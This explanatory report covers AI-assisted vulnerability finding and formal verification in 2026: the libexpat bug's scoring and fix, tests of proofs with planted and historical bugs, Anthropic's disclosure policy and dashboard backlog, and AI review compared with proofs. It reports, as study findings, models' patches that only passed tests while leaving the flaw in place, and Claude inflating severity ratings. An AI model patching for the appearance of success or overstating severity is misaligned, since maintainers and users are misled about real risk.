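Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56132 expat* (2026) has "Arbitrary Code Execution" in its title but lists a severity of medium. Arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker makes a program run instructions of the attacker's choosing, is the worst possible outcome of this bug. The severity rating also accounts for how hard the attack would be.

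The CVE record gives the bug 6.9 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. A table by Oracle (2026) lists the judgements behind that score. The attack requires local access to the machine rather than access over a network. It is highly complex, but needs no special privileges or user action. If it works, it can seriously damage the secrecy and integrity of data and slightly reduce availability, which is whether the program keeps running.

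CVSS turns each judgement into a number and calculates two parts:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22)) ≈ 5.45. The two values of 0.56 stand for high damage to secrecy and integrity, and 0.22 stands for low damage to availability.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.44. Here 0.55 stands for local access and 0.44 for high complexity. The two values of 0.85 mean that the attacker needs no privileges and no help from a user.

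The sum is 6.89, which CVSS rounds up to 6.9. The impact score is close to its maximum of about 5.9, while the exploitability score is well below its maximum of about 3.9, and Red Hat's title reflects only the impact.

A score of 6.9 is also the highest that still counts as medium, so changing any one of three judgements would make the rating high:

| Judgement changed | New score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
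| None | 6.9 | Medium |
| High damage to availability | 7.4 | High |
| Access over a network | 7.7 | High |
| Low attack complexity | 8.0 | High |

At least two of these judgements are debatable. The record lists the impact on availability as low, although a crash is the only effect shown in the published log. Whether an attack can arrive over a network depends on the program using libexpat, since some programs read XML sent by strangers. Claude and Trail of Bits rated the bug's severity high, and the maintainer rated it medium. Pipping warns that CVSS scores are unreliable and that nobody should base decisions on them.

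On June 22 the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the bug's technical impact as total, meaning a successful attacker could control the program completely. It recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. CIRCL also gives a statistical forecast from September 21, which put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 0.1%, lower than for almost 99% of other vulnerabilities.

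### The fix

Fernandez wrote the fix a week after the report arrived, with Gario as co-author. It became pull request 1272, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review and accept. The fix records the shared array's size in a single number that both parsers use. Before adding an entry, libexpat now checks whether the array is full and, if so, doubles its size. Fernandez also removed the old resizing code and added a test that fails if the bug comes back.

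| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20 | Anthropic logs the bug |
| May 28 | Trail of Bits reports it to libexpat |
| June 4 | Fernandez writes the fix |
| June 19 | The CVE record appears |
| June 25 | Libexpat releases version 2.8.2 with the fix |
| July 31 | Red Hat adapts the fix to version 2.5.0 |
| August 17 | Anthropic publishes its record of the bug |
| September 8 | Red Hat and Oracle release fixes for versions 8, 9 and 10 of their Linux systems |

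Libexpat published a fixed release four weeks after the bug was reported. Anthropic lists the patch as released on June 19, but this is probably the day the fix was merged into the project's code. The CVE record was published that day with a link to the pull request, so the flaw was public for six days before users could install a fixed release. Anthropic also lists the maintainer as having acknowledged the bug on May 21, a week before Trail of Bits is supposed to have reported it. Either one of the dates is wrong or the two sides were already in touch.

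### Getting the fix to users

Most Linux users get libexpat from their distribution, the organisation that packages their system, not from the project itself. Distributions often keep an older version and copy individual fixes into it, which avoids unrelated changes but takes extra work. At Red Hat, an AI agent called Ymir did this work for version 2.5.0. Red Hat's customers got the fixes on September 8, 75 days after libexpat released version 2.8.2.

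Debian's *CVE-2026-56132* lists two security advisories but does not date them. DSA-6404-1 covers Debian 13, which moved to version 2.8.2, and DLA-4849-1 covers Debian 12, which kept version 2.5.0 and added the fix. Debian still marks the copy in Debian 12's main archive as vulnerable, because the fixed copy is in a separate security archive. A Debian 12 machine that doesn't fetch updates from the security archive still has the bug.

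Other products also still lacked a fix in September. CIRCL's summary of Red Hat's data from September 21 lists 85 product entries as fixed and 35 as affected. For SUSE, another Linux company, the data from September 15 shows 11 entries with a recommended fixed version and 169 affected. These counts of product entries do not show how many computers were at risk, and some products have probably received fixes since. OSV's entry for the bug, last changed on November 7, lists 11 related SUSE advisories and three for openSUSE, the community version.

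Updates from a distribution may not reach programs that include their own copy of libexpat. Pipping asked maintainers of such copies to update to version 2.8.2.

### The other libexpat flaws of June 2026

Version 2.8.2 fixed 13 vulnerabilities, of which only the out-of-bounds write has been publicly linked to Claude. Pipping (2026) quotes the change log for all 13 in *libexpat 2.8.2 fixes 14 vulnerabilities (integer overflow, out-of-bounds write, ..)* (the 14 in the title is a mistake).

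Nine of the others are integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its variable. Pipping credits these to Kartik Kenchi and himself. Three of the nine are in xmlwf, a command-line tool that comes with libexpat, and the rest are in the library.

The remaining three concern missing checks on when a program may call certain libexpat functions. A program gives libexpat functions, called handlers, to run when the parser reaches, say, a new element. If a handler calls back into libexpat at the wrong moment, it can corrupt memory. Pipping names five people who uncovered this problem, including Steve Stagg, who found it in CPython. Libexpat's first fix, for CVE-2026-50219, left gaps that needed two more fixes. CIRCL's record for one of those gaps, *CVE-2026-56131 (GCVE-0-2026-56131)* (2026), came out four minutes before the record of the bug that Claude found, but the timing is no reason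 to credit Claude with both.

Version 2.8.2 of libexpat is no longer safe. CESNET's *libexpat fixes 5 vulnerabilities*, a notice from the Czech academic network, reports five newer flaws in versions up to 2.11.0. The developers had accepted fixes for all five but had not yet released them. One of the flaws, made public on November 27, lets an attacker stall the parser with a document that takes far too long to process. Even a proof of the no-crash property may not rule out such a flaw, because the property requires a program to finish but sets no time limit.

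## Tests with bugs planted or known in advance

Nobody can count the bugs Claude missed in libexpat and the other libraries, so the share it caught there is unknown. To measure what share of bugs a method catches, researchers need code whose bugs they already know. They can plant new bugs or put back old ones that developers have fixed. Anthropic's October project included a test with planted bugs, and Google DeepMind published one with old bugs in November.

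### What a proof can miss

*Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, by Regehr and Livinskii, discusses the difficulty of finding bugs in Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has kept a function's meaning when rewriting it to run faster. False alarms are fairly easy to find by running Alive2 on many rewrites and looking closely at each error it reports. Missed errors are much harder to find, because a test needs two functions that behave differently, and the compiler rarely makes such a mistake.

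Regehr and Livinskii therefore made their own test cases. A program generator wrote a random function and then changed it slightly. They ran both versions and kept only the pairs that gave different results, so if Alive2 accepted one of these pairs as equivalent, it had missed an error.

A proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean is less likely to fail in this way because its kernel checks every proof step. Planted bugs therefore mainly test the specification, which may be too weak to rule them out.

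Andrews and Zhang used this idea in their review of the CPython functions that Claude copied into Lean. For every theorem, a reviewing agent asks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. They give three broken versions of the function that computes the length of a range. One always crashes, one returns 0 for very large numbers, and one is off by one when counting down. All three satisfy the statement "if the function returns an answer, the answer is at least 0", so a proof of that statement would miss all three bugs. None satisfies "the function always returns the right count". In the project's first attempt, every proof was valid, but fewer than half of the functions that the reviewer checked had a proof of anything useful.

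Planted errors can also expose a bad translation into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 test by Cornish and colleagues. A model had to express in Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model restricted x to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

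### The Python interpreter

The October test used Claude's Python interpreter, which is written in Rust. Claude proved it correct with Verus, a verification tool for Rust. In Verus, each function can have a specification that states what the function may assume and what its result must satisfy. Like Dafny, Verus turns these specifications into proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver. The proof is about Rust source code, so unlike the no-crash proofs, it relies on the compiler being correct.

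Division is a simple example of how a specification can rule out wrong answers. In Python, −7 // 2 is −4 because the operator rounds down. Rust's ordinary division rounds towards zero and gives −3, so a Python interpreter written in Rust would be wrong if it used Rust's division directly. When a is divided by a positive b, the specification can require the result to be a whole number q for which the remainder a − qb is at least 0 and less than b. A result of −4 leaves a remainder of −7 + 8 = 1, which meets the requirement, but −3 leaves −7 + 6 = −1, so the proof fails.

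Random testing would find that mistake quickly, but it could easily miss one that affects only a single pair of numbers. Suppose an interpreter stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so they range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. Dividing −2^63 by −1 should give 2^63, which is one too large to store. A test that picks both numbers completely at random has one chance in 2^128 of picking this pair. Good test generators try extreme values more often, but that only helps with the cases their developers thought of. A proof that the result always fits in 64 bits has to cover every pair, including this one.

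### The seven planted bugs

The researchers planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five, and the proof caught all seven. OpenNET describes the interpreter but gives no details of the planted bugs, which may have been quite different from these division examples.

The separate comparison with CPython, on more than 1.7 million random programs, gives some idea of which bugs random testing can find. In a run of that size, a bug that affects one program in 570,000 has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once, but for a bug that affects one in 100 million, the chance is below 2%. A bug could also go unnoticed if it affected only the 850 or so programs whose results already differed for a known reason.

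Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition. The comparison is therefore needed to check the proof's description of Python against CPython itself. The planted bugs test whether that description is strict enough to exclude a faulty interpreter.

Seven bugs are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed. A method that catches 90% of such bugs would catch all seven nearly half the time, and one that catches 65% would do so about one time in 20. The evidence that the proof did better than random testing is somewhat stronger. The proof caught five bugs that random testing missed, and missed none that random testing caught. If the two methods were equally likely to come out ahead on each of those five bugs, the proof would come out ahead on all five one time in 32.

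The choice of bugs limits this test more than their small number does, because the researchers planted them where the specification applied. If a change makes the interpreter violate its specification, no valid proof can exist, so a sound verifier should get a perfect score. The test does show that the specification was strict enough to exclude these seven bugs, which is useful because specifications can be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models wrote specifications for Verus that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures. The test cannot show how many mistakes fall outside the specification, which even a perfect proof would miss.

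With Verus, catching a bug normally means that the verifier rejects the changed program. But the verifier can also reject a correct program, for example when a harmless rewrite of a loop leaves the solver without a hint it needs. A proof that broke after every edit would count as catching all seven bugs, even though it could not distinguish them from harmless changes. Researchers can check for this by also making harmless changes and seeing whether the proof still works or is easy to repair. OpenNET does not mention such a check.

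The result gives little evidence of how many bugs the no-crash proofs would catch in the 123 libraries, because those proofs use a much weaker specification. An interpreter that calculates −7 // 2 as −3 would satisfy the no-crash property unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the answer.

### Old bugs in Signal's code

Google DeepMind's test was part of a project to verify the security of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol, its rules for exchanging encrypted messages. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues described in *AlphaProof Code* how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation.

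An agent working with people wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then wrote the proofs without human guidance, and Lean's kernel checked them. The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

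The properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. By itself, this could mean either that the code was sound or that the method was bad at finding bugs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers put two historical bugs, which it does not name, back into test versions of the program. The agents then proved that each bug violated a security theorem, which helps to distinguish the two explanations.

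Schneier quotes a slightly different account from *WIRED*, in which the researchers ran AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. An older version may differ from the current one in many ways, so a proof could fail for some other reason. Putting one bug back into the current code is a cleaner test because almost everything else stays the same. EconoTimes' account is probably the accurate one, since the web address of the paper's chapter on historical bugs contains the words "bug injection".

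A checked proof that the program violates a theorem is stronger evidence of a bug than a failed proof, provided the model of the program is right. Even a harmless edit can break a proof, but it would not make the theorem false.

Both bugs violated theorems in the symbolic model, which assumes that nobody can break encryption without the key. This model works well for finding mistakes in how a program uses cryptography, such as forgetting to check a signature. The project also produced computational proofs, which treat an attacker as a program with limited computing power and a small chance of success. The two bugs don't directly test how well those proofs catch bugs.

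EconoTimes reports that the proofs were also limited to a small command-line program linked with libsignal, and covered only setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages in them. They did not cover key generation, so a historical bug there would have been outside the test.

### Comparing the two tests

| | Python interpreter | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the code under test | Claude | Signal's developers |
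| Bugs | Seven planted bugs | Two historical bugs |
| Code that the proof covers | Rust source code | AArch64 machine code |
| Result | The proof caught all seven | Proofs showed that both violated a theorem |
| Random testing | Missed five | No reported comparison |

The Signal bugs are more realistic than invented ones because they were mistakes in real software. A researcher who invents a bug may choose one that is unusually easy or hard to find, perhaps without meaning to. But historical bugs are not a fair sample either, since they include only bugs that somebody found. A method could catch all of them and still miss the kinds of bug that people tend to overlook.

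Developers usually publish their fixes, so a language model may have seen a historical bug and its repair during training. Lean checks the proof the same way whether or not the model remembered the bug, so the violation is still real. But it is unclear whether the agents would have found the bug if nobody had found it before, a problem that newly planted bugs avoid.

Two bugs are even weaker evidence than seven of how often a method succeeds, because a method that catches only half of such bugs would still catch both one time in four. The Signal test is better evidence that the approach can work on software people wrote for everyday use, whereas Claude could write the Python interpreter in a way that made the proof easier.

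Random testing is also a rather weak baseline, because language models can find bugs by reading code. A better comparison would have a model review the interpreter with the same seven bugs in it, without proving anything formally. Anthropic compared several such methods on historical logic bugs in the study it published on December 2. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that code review by an AI agent and informal correctness proofs worked best. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and any step it can't justify points to a possible bug. This is likely to take much less work than a formal proof, but no kernel checks the argument, so the model can accept a faulty step and miss a bug.

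## How maintainers were told, and what was fixed

Claude repaired bugs in the researchers' own copies of the libraries so it could finish its proofs. Users are no safer until a library's maintainers learn of the bug, accept a fix and release it. Anthropic reports vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainers privately and withholding the details until a fix exists or a deadline passes.

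### The disclosure policy, step by step

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the rules, and the company's public dashboard describes how they work in practice. A finding normally goes through five steps:

1. Claude produces a candidate, which is a crash or a suspected vulnerability that no person has checked.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report. Trail of Bits checked the libexpat bug.
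3. The maintainers receive the report privately. A label tells them that AI found the bug, and the report includes a candidate patch if Anthropic's tools produced one.
4. The maintainers have until a deadline to fix the bug. If they don't reply, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator, an organisation that helps the people who find flaws reach the people who can fix them.
5. Anthropic publishes the details when the deadline passes. If a patch comes out first, it generally waits a few more weeks before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

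Anthropic also undertakes not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace.

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for bugs that it reports from January 1, 2027. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) ("AI finds vulnerabilities too fast") compares the old and new rules:

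| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for lower severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Time to reply before Anthropic turns to a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline if attackers already exploit the bug | 7 days | 7 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will also agree to longer schedules for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard.

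The old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months because other researchers were unlikely to find it. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AI has made flaws less likely to stay private that long. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, is making a similar change more slowly. It will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

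Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is a real problem. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the public ledger for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find vulnerabilities with Claude. Garrity counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

If Anthropic reports a serious bug on December 31, 2026, the deadline is March 31, 2027. Because of the change, reporting it a day later makes the deadline two months earlier, on January 31, 2027.

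Severity also matters more under the new rules because it determines the deadline. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. A bug like the one in libexpat, which its maintainer rated medium, would therefore have a deadline of 45 days.

Anthropic's policy is less clear about when details are shared after a patch. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that Anthropic promised in one sentence to share details once a patch was out, and in another to wait 45 days. The new policy repeats both sentences with shorter times. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a short notice first and the full technical details later. That would fit the libexpat case, in which the CVE record appeared before the fixed release and Anthropic published its own record 53 days after the release.

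### What is public about the bugs from the proof work

The policy covers vulnerabilities that Anthropic finds in open-source software, so it should also cover those from the proof work. Each bug has its own 90-day deadline, which falls in January 2027 for bugs that Anthropic reported around the October announcement.

More details may therefore come out that month. Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 extra days to fix high-severity and critical bugs that were already past the old deadline in November. On January 1, Anthropic will start publishing the ones that are still unfixed, according to IT之家.

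Some of the hundreds of bugs may never go through this process, because the policy is about vulnerabilities. If a failed assertion has no effect on security, a maintainer can fix it in public without a CVE or a security advisory.

Fixes for bugs in libraries other than libexpat may already be public, since Anthropic's dashboard lists CVEs in dozens of projects. But its entries don't show which bugs came from proof attempts, and trying to identify those bugs from their descriptions would be guesswork.

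It is also unclear how many of Claude's hundreds of fixes the original projects accepted, because OpenNET does not report the number. Even the libexpat fix is not clearly Claude's, because it is credited to two people.

### From a patch to a fix

A patch that lets a proof continue may contain the same few lines as the fix that users eventually receive. But first the maintainers have to accept the patch or write their own, and release a new version. Distributions then have to pass it on, and users have to install it. For libexpat, the update for Red Hat's customers came more than three months after the report.

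Maintainers have good reason to examine a language model's patches closely. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause. They sometimes also changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways.

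A no-crash proof would catch some of these failures. If the entry point reaches a faulty write by two routes and a patch covers only one, the proof obligation for the write is still false. But the proof would not reveal a change in behaviour, or a second copy of the bug in code that the entry point never calls. The results probably understate how well Claude could repair a simple missing check, because they come from six difficult cases and from models older than the best ones available in October.

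If the maintainers write their own fix, someone has to prove the theorem again for the released version, because its machine code differs from that of the program Claude verified.

### The dashboard's totals

As of November 2, 2026, the date of the latest figures on its dashboard, Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Most of the details are still secret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the same totals on November 30.

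These figures cover all of Claude's bug-finding in open-source software since November 2025, by any method. The proof work may account for only a small part of them.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
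| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Direct reports, which make up 63% of the total, did not have the same outside check, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Under the policy, a human researcher has "generally" confirmed each finding, so either Anthropic's own staff checked many of the direct reports or exceptions are common.

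The dashboard's main page describes the 629 fixes as released by maintainers, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has landed. A landed patch can be in the project's code but not yet in a release, as probably happened with libexpat. The figure doesn't measure how many fixes users have installed, and it could also undercount fixes, because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without telling the person who reported it.

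Totals on the dashboard can also go down. The number of reports was lower on November 2 than a month earlier because Anthropic had stopped counting many that duplicated its other findings and had withdrawn some findings.

Garrity found a larger discrepancy a couple of months earlier, when the dashboard showed 421 patched vulnerabilities but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Part of the difference may come from the delay between a patch and full publication. That delay would not explain why the ledger's list of CVEs had 70 entries while its main table had 82, which looks more like poor record-keeping.

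### Why fixes lag behind reports

Anthropic says human review limits how many bugs it can report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November 2, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after that review. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. At least 28,000 more candidates had received neither an outside review nor a direct report.

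The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the share of real bugs among those they didn't review could be much lower. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* made this point about an earlier set of 1,900 reviewed findings, which were unlikely to be a random sample. The 94% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

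More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. According to Help Net Security, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of 1,596 reports (91%) by May 22. By November 2, that share had fallen to 71%. Over the same period, the share with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
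|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 vulnerabilities in those 164 days, about three a day. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This is a rough estimate, since some reports may be wrong and maintainers may decide that others don't need a fix.

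Maintainers have to spend time checking even false reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer tool curl, received five findings from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings in one project are too few to contradict the 94% figure.

Inflated severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Claude rated one flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such facts about how people deploy a program are hard to see in its source code. A maintainer who works through reports in the order of Claude's ratings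 could easily start with less serious flaws.

Reports have improved, though. According to *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, most AI reports in 2025 were probably worthless. By July 2026, a report usually pointed to a real bug, although the severity was still often wrong. Maintainers can't safely ignore reports that are usually right, so the workload is harder to avoid.

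Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft tried to do more of the checking before reporting bugs to maintainers. In a pilot with six open-source projects, the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports. That still averages 16.5 per project, about twice the average on Anthropic's dashboard.

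In May, Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* quoted Anthropic as saying that vulnerabilities are much easier to find than to fix. By then, the company had partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later described $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can pay for Claude to write and test patches, but not for the time maintainers spend reviewing them.

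Projects can also sign up for a faster service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. Claude regularly scans their code for free, and they receive the findings without waiting for human review, so maintainers have to find the false positives themselves. Anthropic therefore intends the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious bugs, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

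Bugs found by AI still create work after a maintainer accepts a fix. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which develops the Linux distribution Ubuntu, now updates its stable releases every two weeks because AI finds so many bugs.

### OSS Verify

Theorem's OSS Verify service offers an open-source project a free no-crash proof or, if bugs prevent the proof, the patches the project needs.

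A patch that comes with a finished proof could save a maintainer more work than an ordinary bug report, because the maintainer knows that the patched program cannot crash under the conditions of the proof. The maintainer still has to check that the patch does not break anything else, and a project with few active developers may not have anyone free to do that.

A proof also applies to only one compiled version of a program. When developers change code that the entry point reaches, someone has to prove the new version, although much of the old proof may still work. The offer would be much more useful to an active project if Theorem repeated the proof for each release. It is unclear how many projects have accepted the offer or merged patches from it.

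### Which proofs are public

The first proofs to become public cover 60 of the 239 entry points that Claude verified, in 25 of the 123 libraries. Anyone can check a published proof by running Rocq. For the other 179 entry points, outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic and Theorem report.

Anthropic is publishing only the proofs that needed no code changes. At least some of the others are missing because publishing them would reveal bugs before users had a fix. Where Claude repaired a bug, the proof describes the repaired machine code, which a reader could compare with the public version to find what changed.

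Disclosure may not account for all 179 unpublished proofs. If it did, three-quarters of the verified entry points would have needed repairs. That could be true because Claude found hundreds of bugs, and a single bug in code that several entry points share would hold back all their proofs. But the 60 published proofs are only a first release, and Anthropic may have others that are safe to publish but not ready. At the average length of 750,000 lines, the unpublished proofs would total about 134 million lines. A library's absence from the first release is therefore not evidence that it has an unfixed bug.

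If Anthropic is withholding proofs mainly to keep unfixed bugs secret, it should be able to publish many more during 2027, as maintainers release fixes and the deadlines pass. The existing proof may need little work if maintainers used Claude's patch unchanged, but if they wrote their own, Claude would first have to verify the version they released.

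## What proofs found and missed in other projects

News reports compare Claude's proof work with fuzzing, which had missed hundreds of the bugs Claude found in the 123 libraries. They do not compare it with AI review, in which a model reads the code and tests for suspected bugs without proving anything. If AI review would have found the same bugs, proofs would be unnecessary for finding bugs, but they would still be evidence that no more bugs of that kind remain.

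### What an AI review finds without a proof

In October 2026, pancake, the maintainer of radare2, requested a scan from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Radare2 is a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its code has over a million lines and had been fuzzed for years, and pancake had also fixed the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak tool found early in the year. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake wrote that 372 new reports arrived two weeks after the request, with no false positives. Without needing a proof, the scanner builds the program with AddressSanitizer, runs it and produces an input that reproduces each bug.

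Even so, one AI review can miss a lot, since Daybreak had left hundreds of bugs for Claude.

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, describes a way to estimate how many bugs two searches both missed. The method comes from counting frogs in a pond, where you catch some frogs, mark them, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. If one search finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are found by both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

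Suppose a review finds 20 bugs in a library and an attempted proof finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 bugs. The two lists contain 30 different bugs, so about 30 remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same easy bugs. This rough calculation for the 123 libraries would require a separate review of the unrepaired code.

### The Monad blockchain

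Category Labs also compared reviews and proofs on real bugs. Monad is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. To save time, they agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept a transaction, they know only what the sender's balance was three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees.

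The main theorem is that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when the network's computers execute it. If a transaction cannot pay, the computers stop processing the block and the whole chain halts. Category Labs proved this in Rocq for a model of the design in July 2025. The proof took four person-weeks by hand, because AI agents were still poor at Rocq.

This work exposed a gap in the first written design, which checked after each transaction that the sender had not spent the reserve. An account's owner can authorise a program to act for the account, so a transaction that Bob sends can also spend Alice's money. If the network has already accepted a transaction from Alice, she may then be unable to pay its fee. The proof must show that Alice can pay, and checking Bob's balance does not help with that.

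In June 2026, Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same design document to review. Claude missed this bug and found a different, perhaps subtler one, which human reviewers and the Rocq proof had also found. Category Labs ran similar trials on three more bugs:

| Bug | How it first came to light | Opus 4.8's review |
|---|---|---|
| The balance check covers only the sender | Modelling and proof in Rocq | Missed it |
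| A change to the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Formal verification of the design | Found it |
| Parallel execution relies on an unrecorded assumption | A crash on the test network | Missed it |
| C++ code reads past the end of an array | Proof about the C++ code | Missed it |

Proof work exposed two bugs that Claude's review missed. In the C++ bug, the code read past the end of one array into the next. This looks harmless because the arrays were adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard forbids it, and a compiler may produce wrong code as a result. Claude missed the bug even though the prompt asked specifically about this kind of mistake.

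Two bugs are not much evidence, and Category Labs acknowledges that its samples are too small for firm conclusions. The choice of bugs also favours proofs, because most of them were found during proof work. A fairer test would also include bugs that reviewers found, and count how many of those the proofs missed.

Newer models may also need less help from proofs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the timing bug in a review but found it when attempting a Rocq proof. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only false bugs in a review, then found the real one after reading an old proof of a different design. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it by review alone, as Opus 4.8 did in June. Opus 4.8 may have seen discussions of the bug during training, though, so its success does not necessarily mean it was better at reviewing.

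The parallel-execution bug suggests that a precise specification can help find bugs even without a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated code reviews. Category Labs then gave Claude a formal specification of the faulty function in Rocq and asked for a proof sketch, but Claude's sketch was wrong. When the company asked for a counterexample instead, Claude found the bug.

This was a single conversation, and asking for a counterexample straight after a proof sketch hints that the sketch is wrong. But Category Labs has often seen the same thing in its own work, where agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when somebody asks for one. The company now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, and fixes the design before starting the proof.

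An OSS-Fuzz entry point already has a specification, so a model can look for counterexamples without proving anything. It might find many of the bugs that Claude found in the 123 libraries, but only a finished proof would show that none are left.

### A Linux driver and the Claude Agent SDK

Verification projects also find bugs by means other than proof. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes the company Runtime Verification's work on Linux kernel code that reads format descriptions from USB video devices such as webcams. Developers had already fixed two memory-safety vulnerabilities in that code, from 2008 and 2024, and attackers had exploited the later one.

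The company rewrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory-safety errors. It then ran the C and Rust versions on the same inputs to check that they behaved alike. One difference arose only because the researchers had compiled the C code without an option that the kernel uses. In the final run, the versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs.

While looking into that difference, the researchers noticed that both versions computed the same wrong buffer size. The calculation could overflow, so the driver recorded a size that was much too small or zero. This does not cause a memory-safety error, because the code that copies images takes its limits from the memory actually allocated. But it can make the device's setup fail, which is worse on kernels that treat warnings as fatal.

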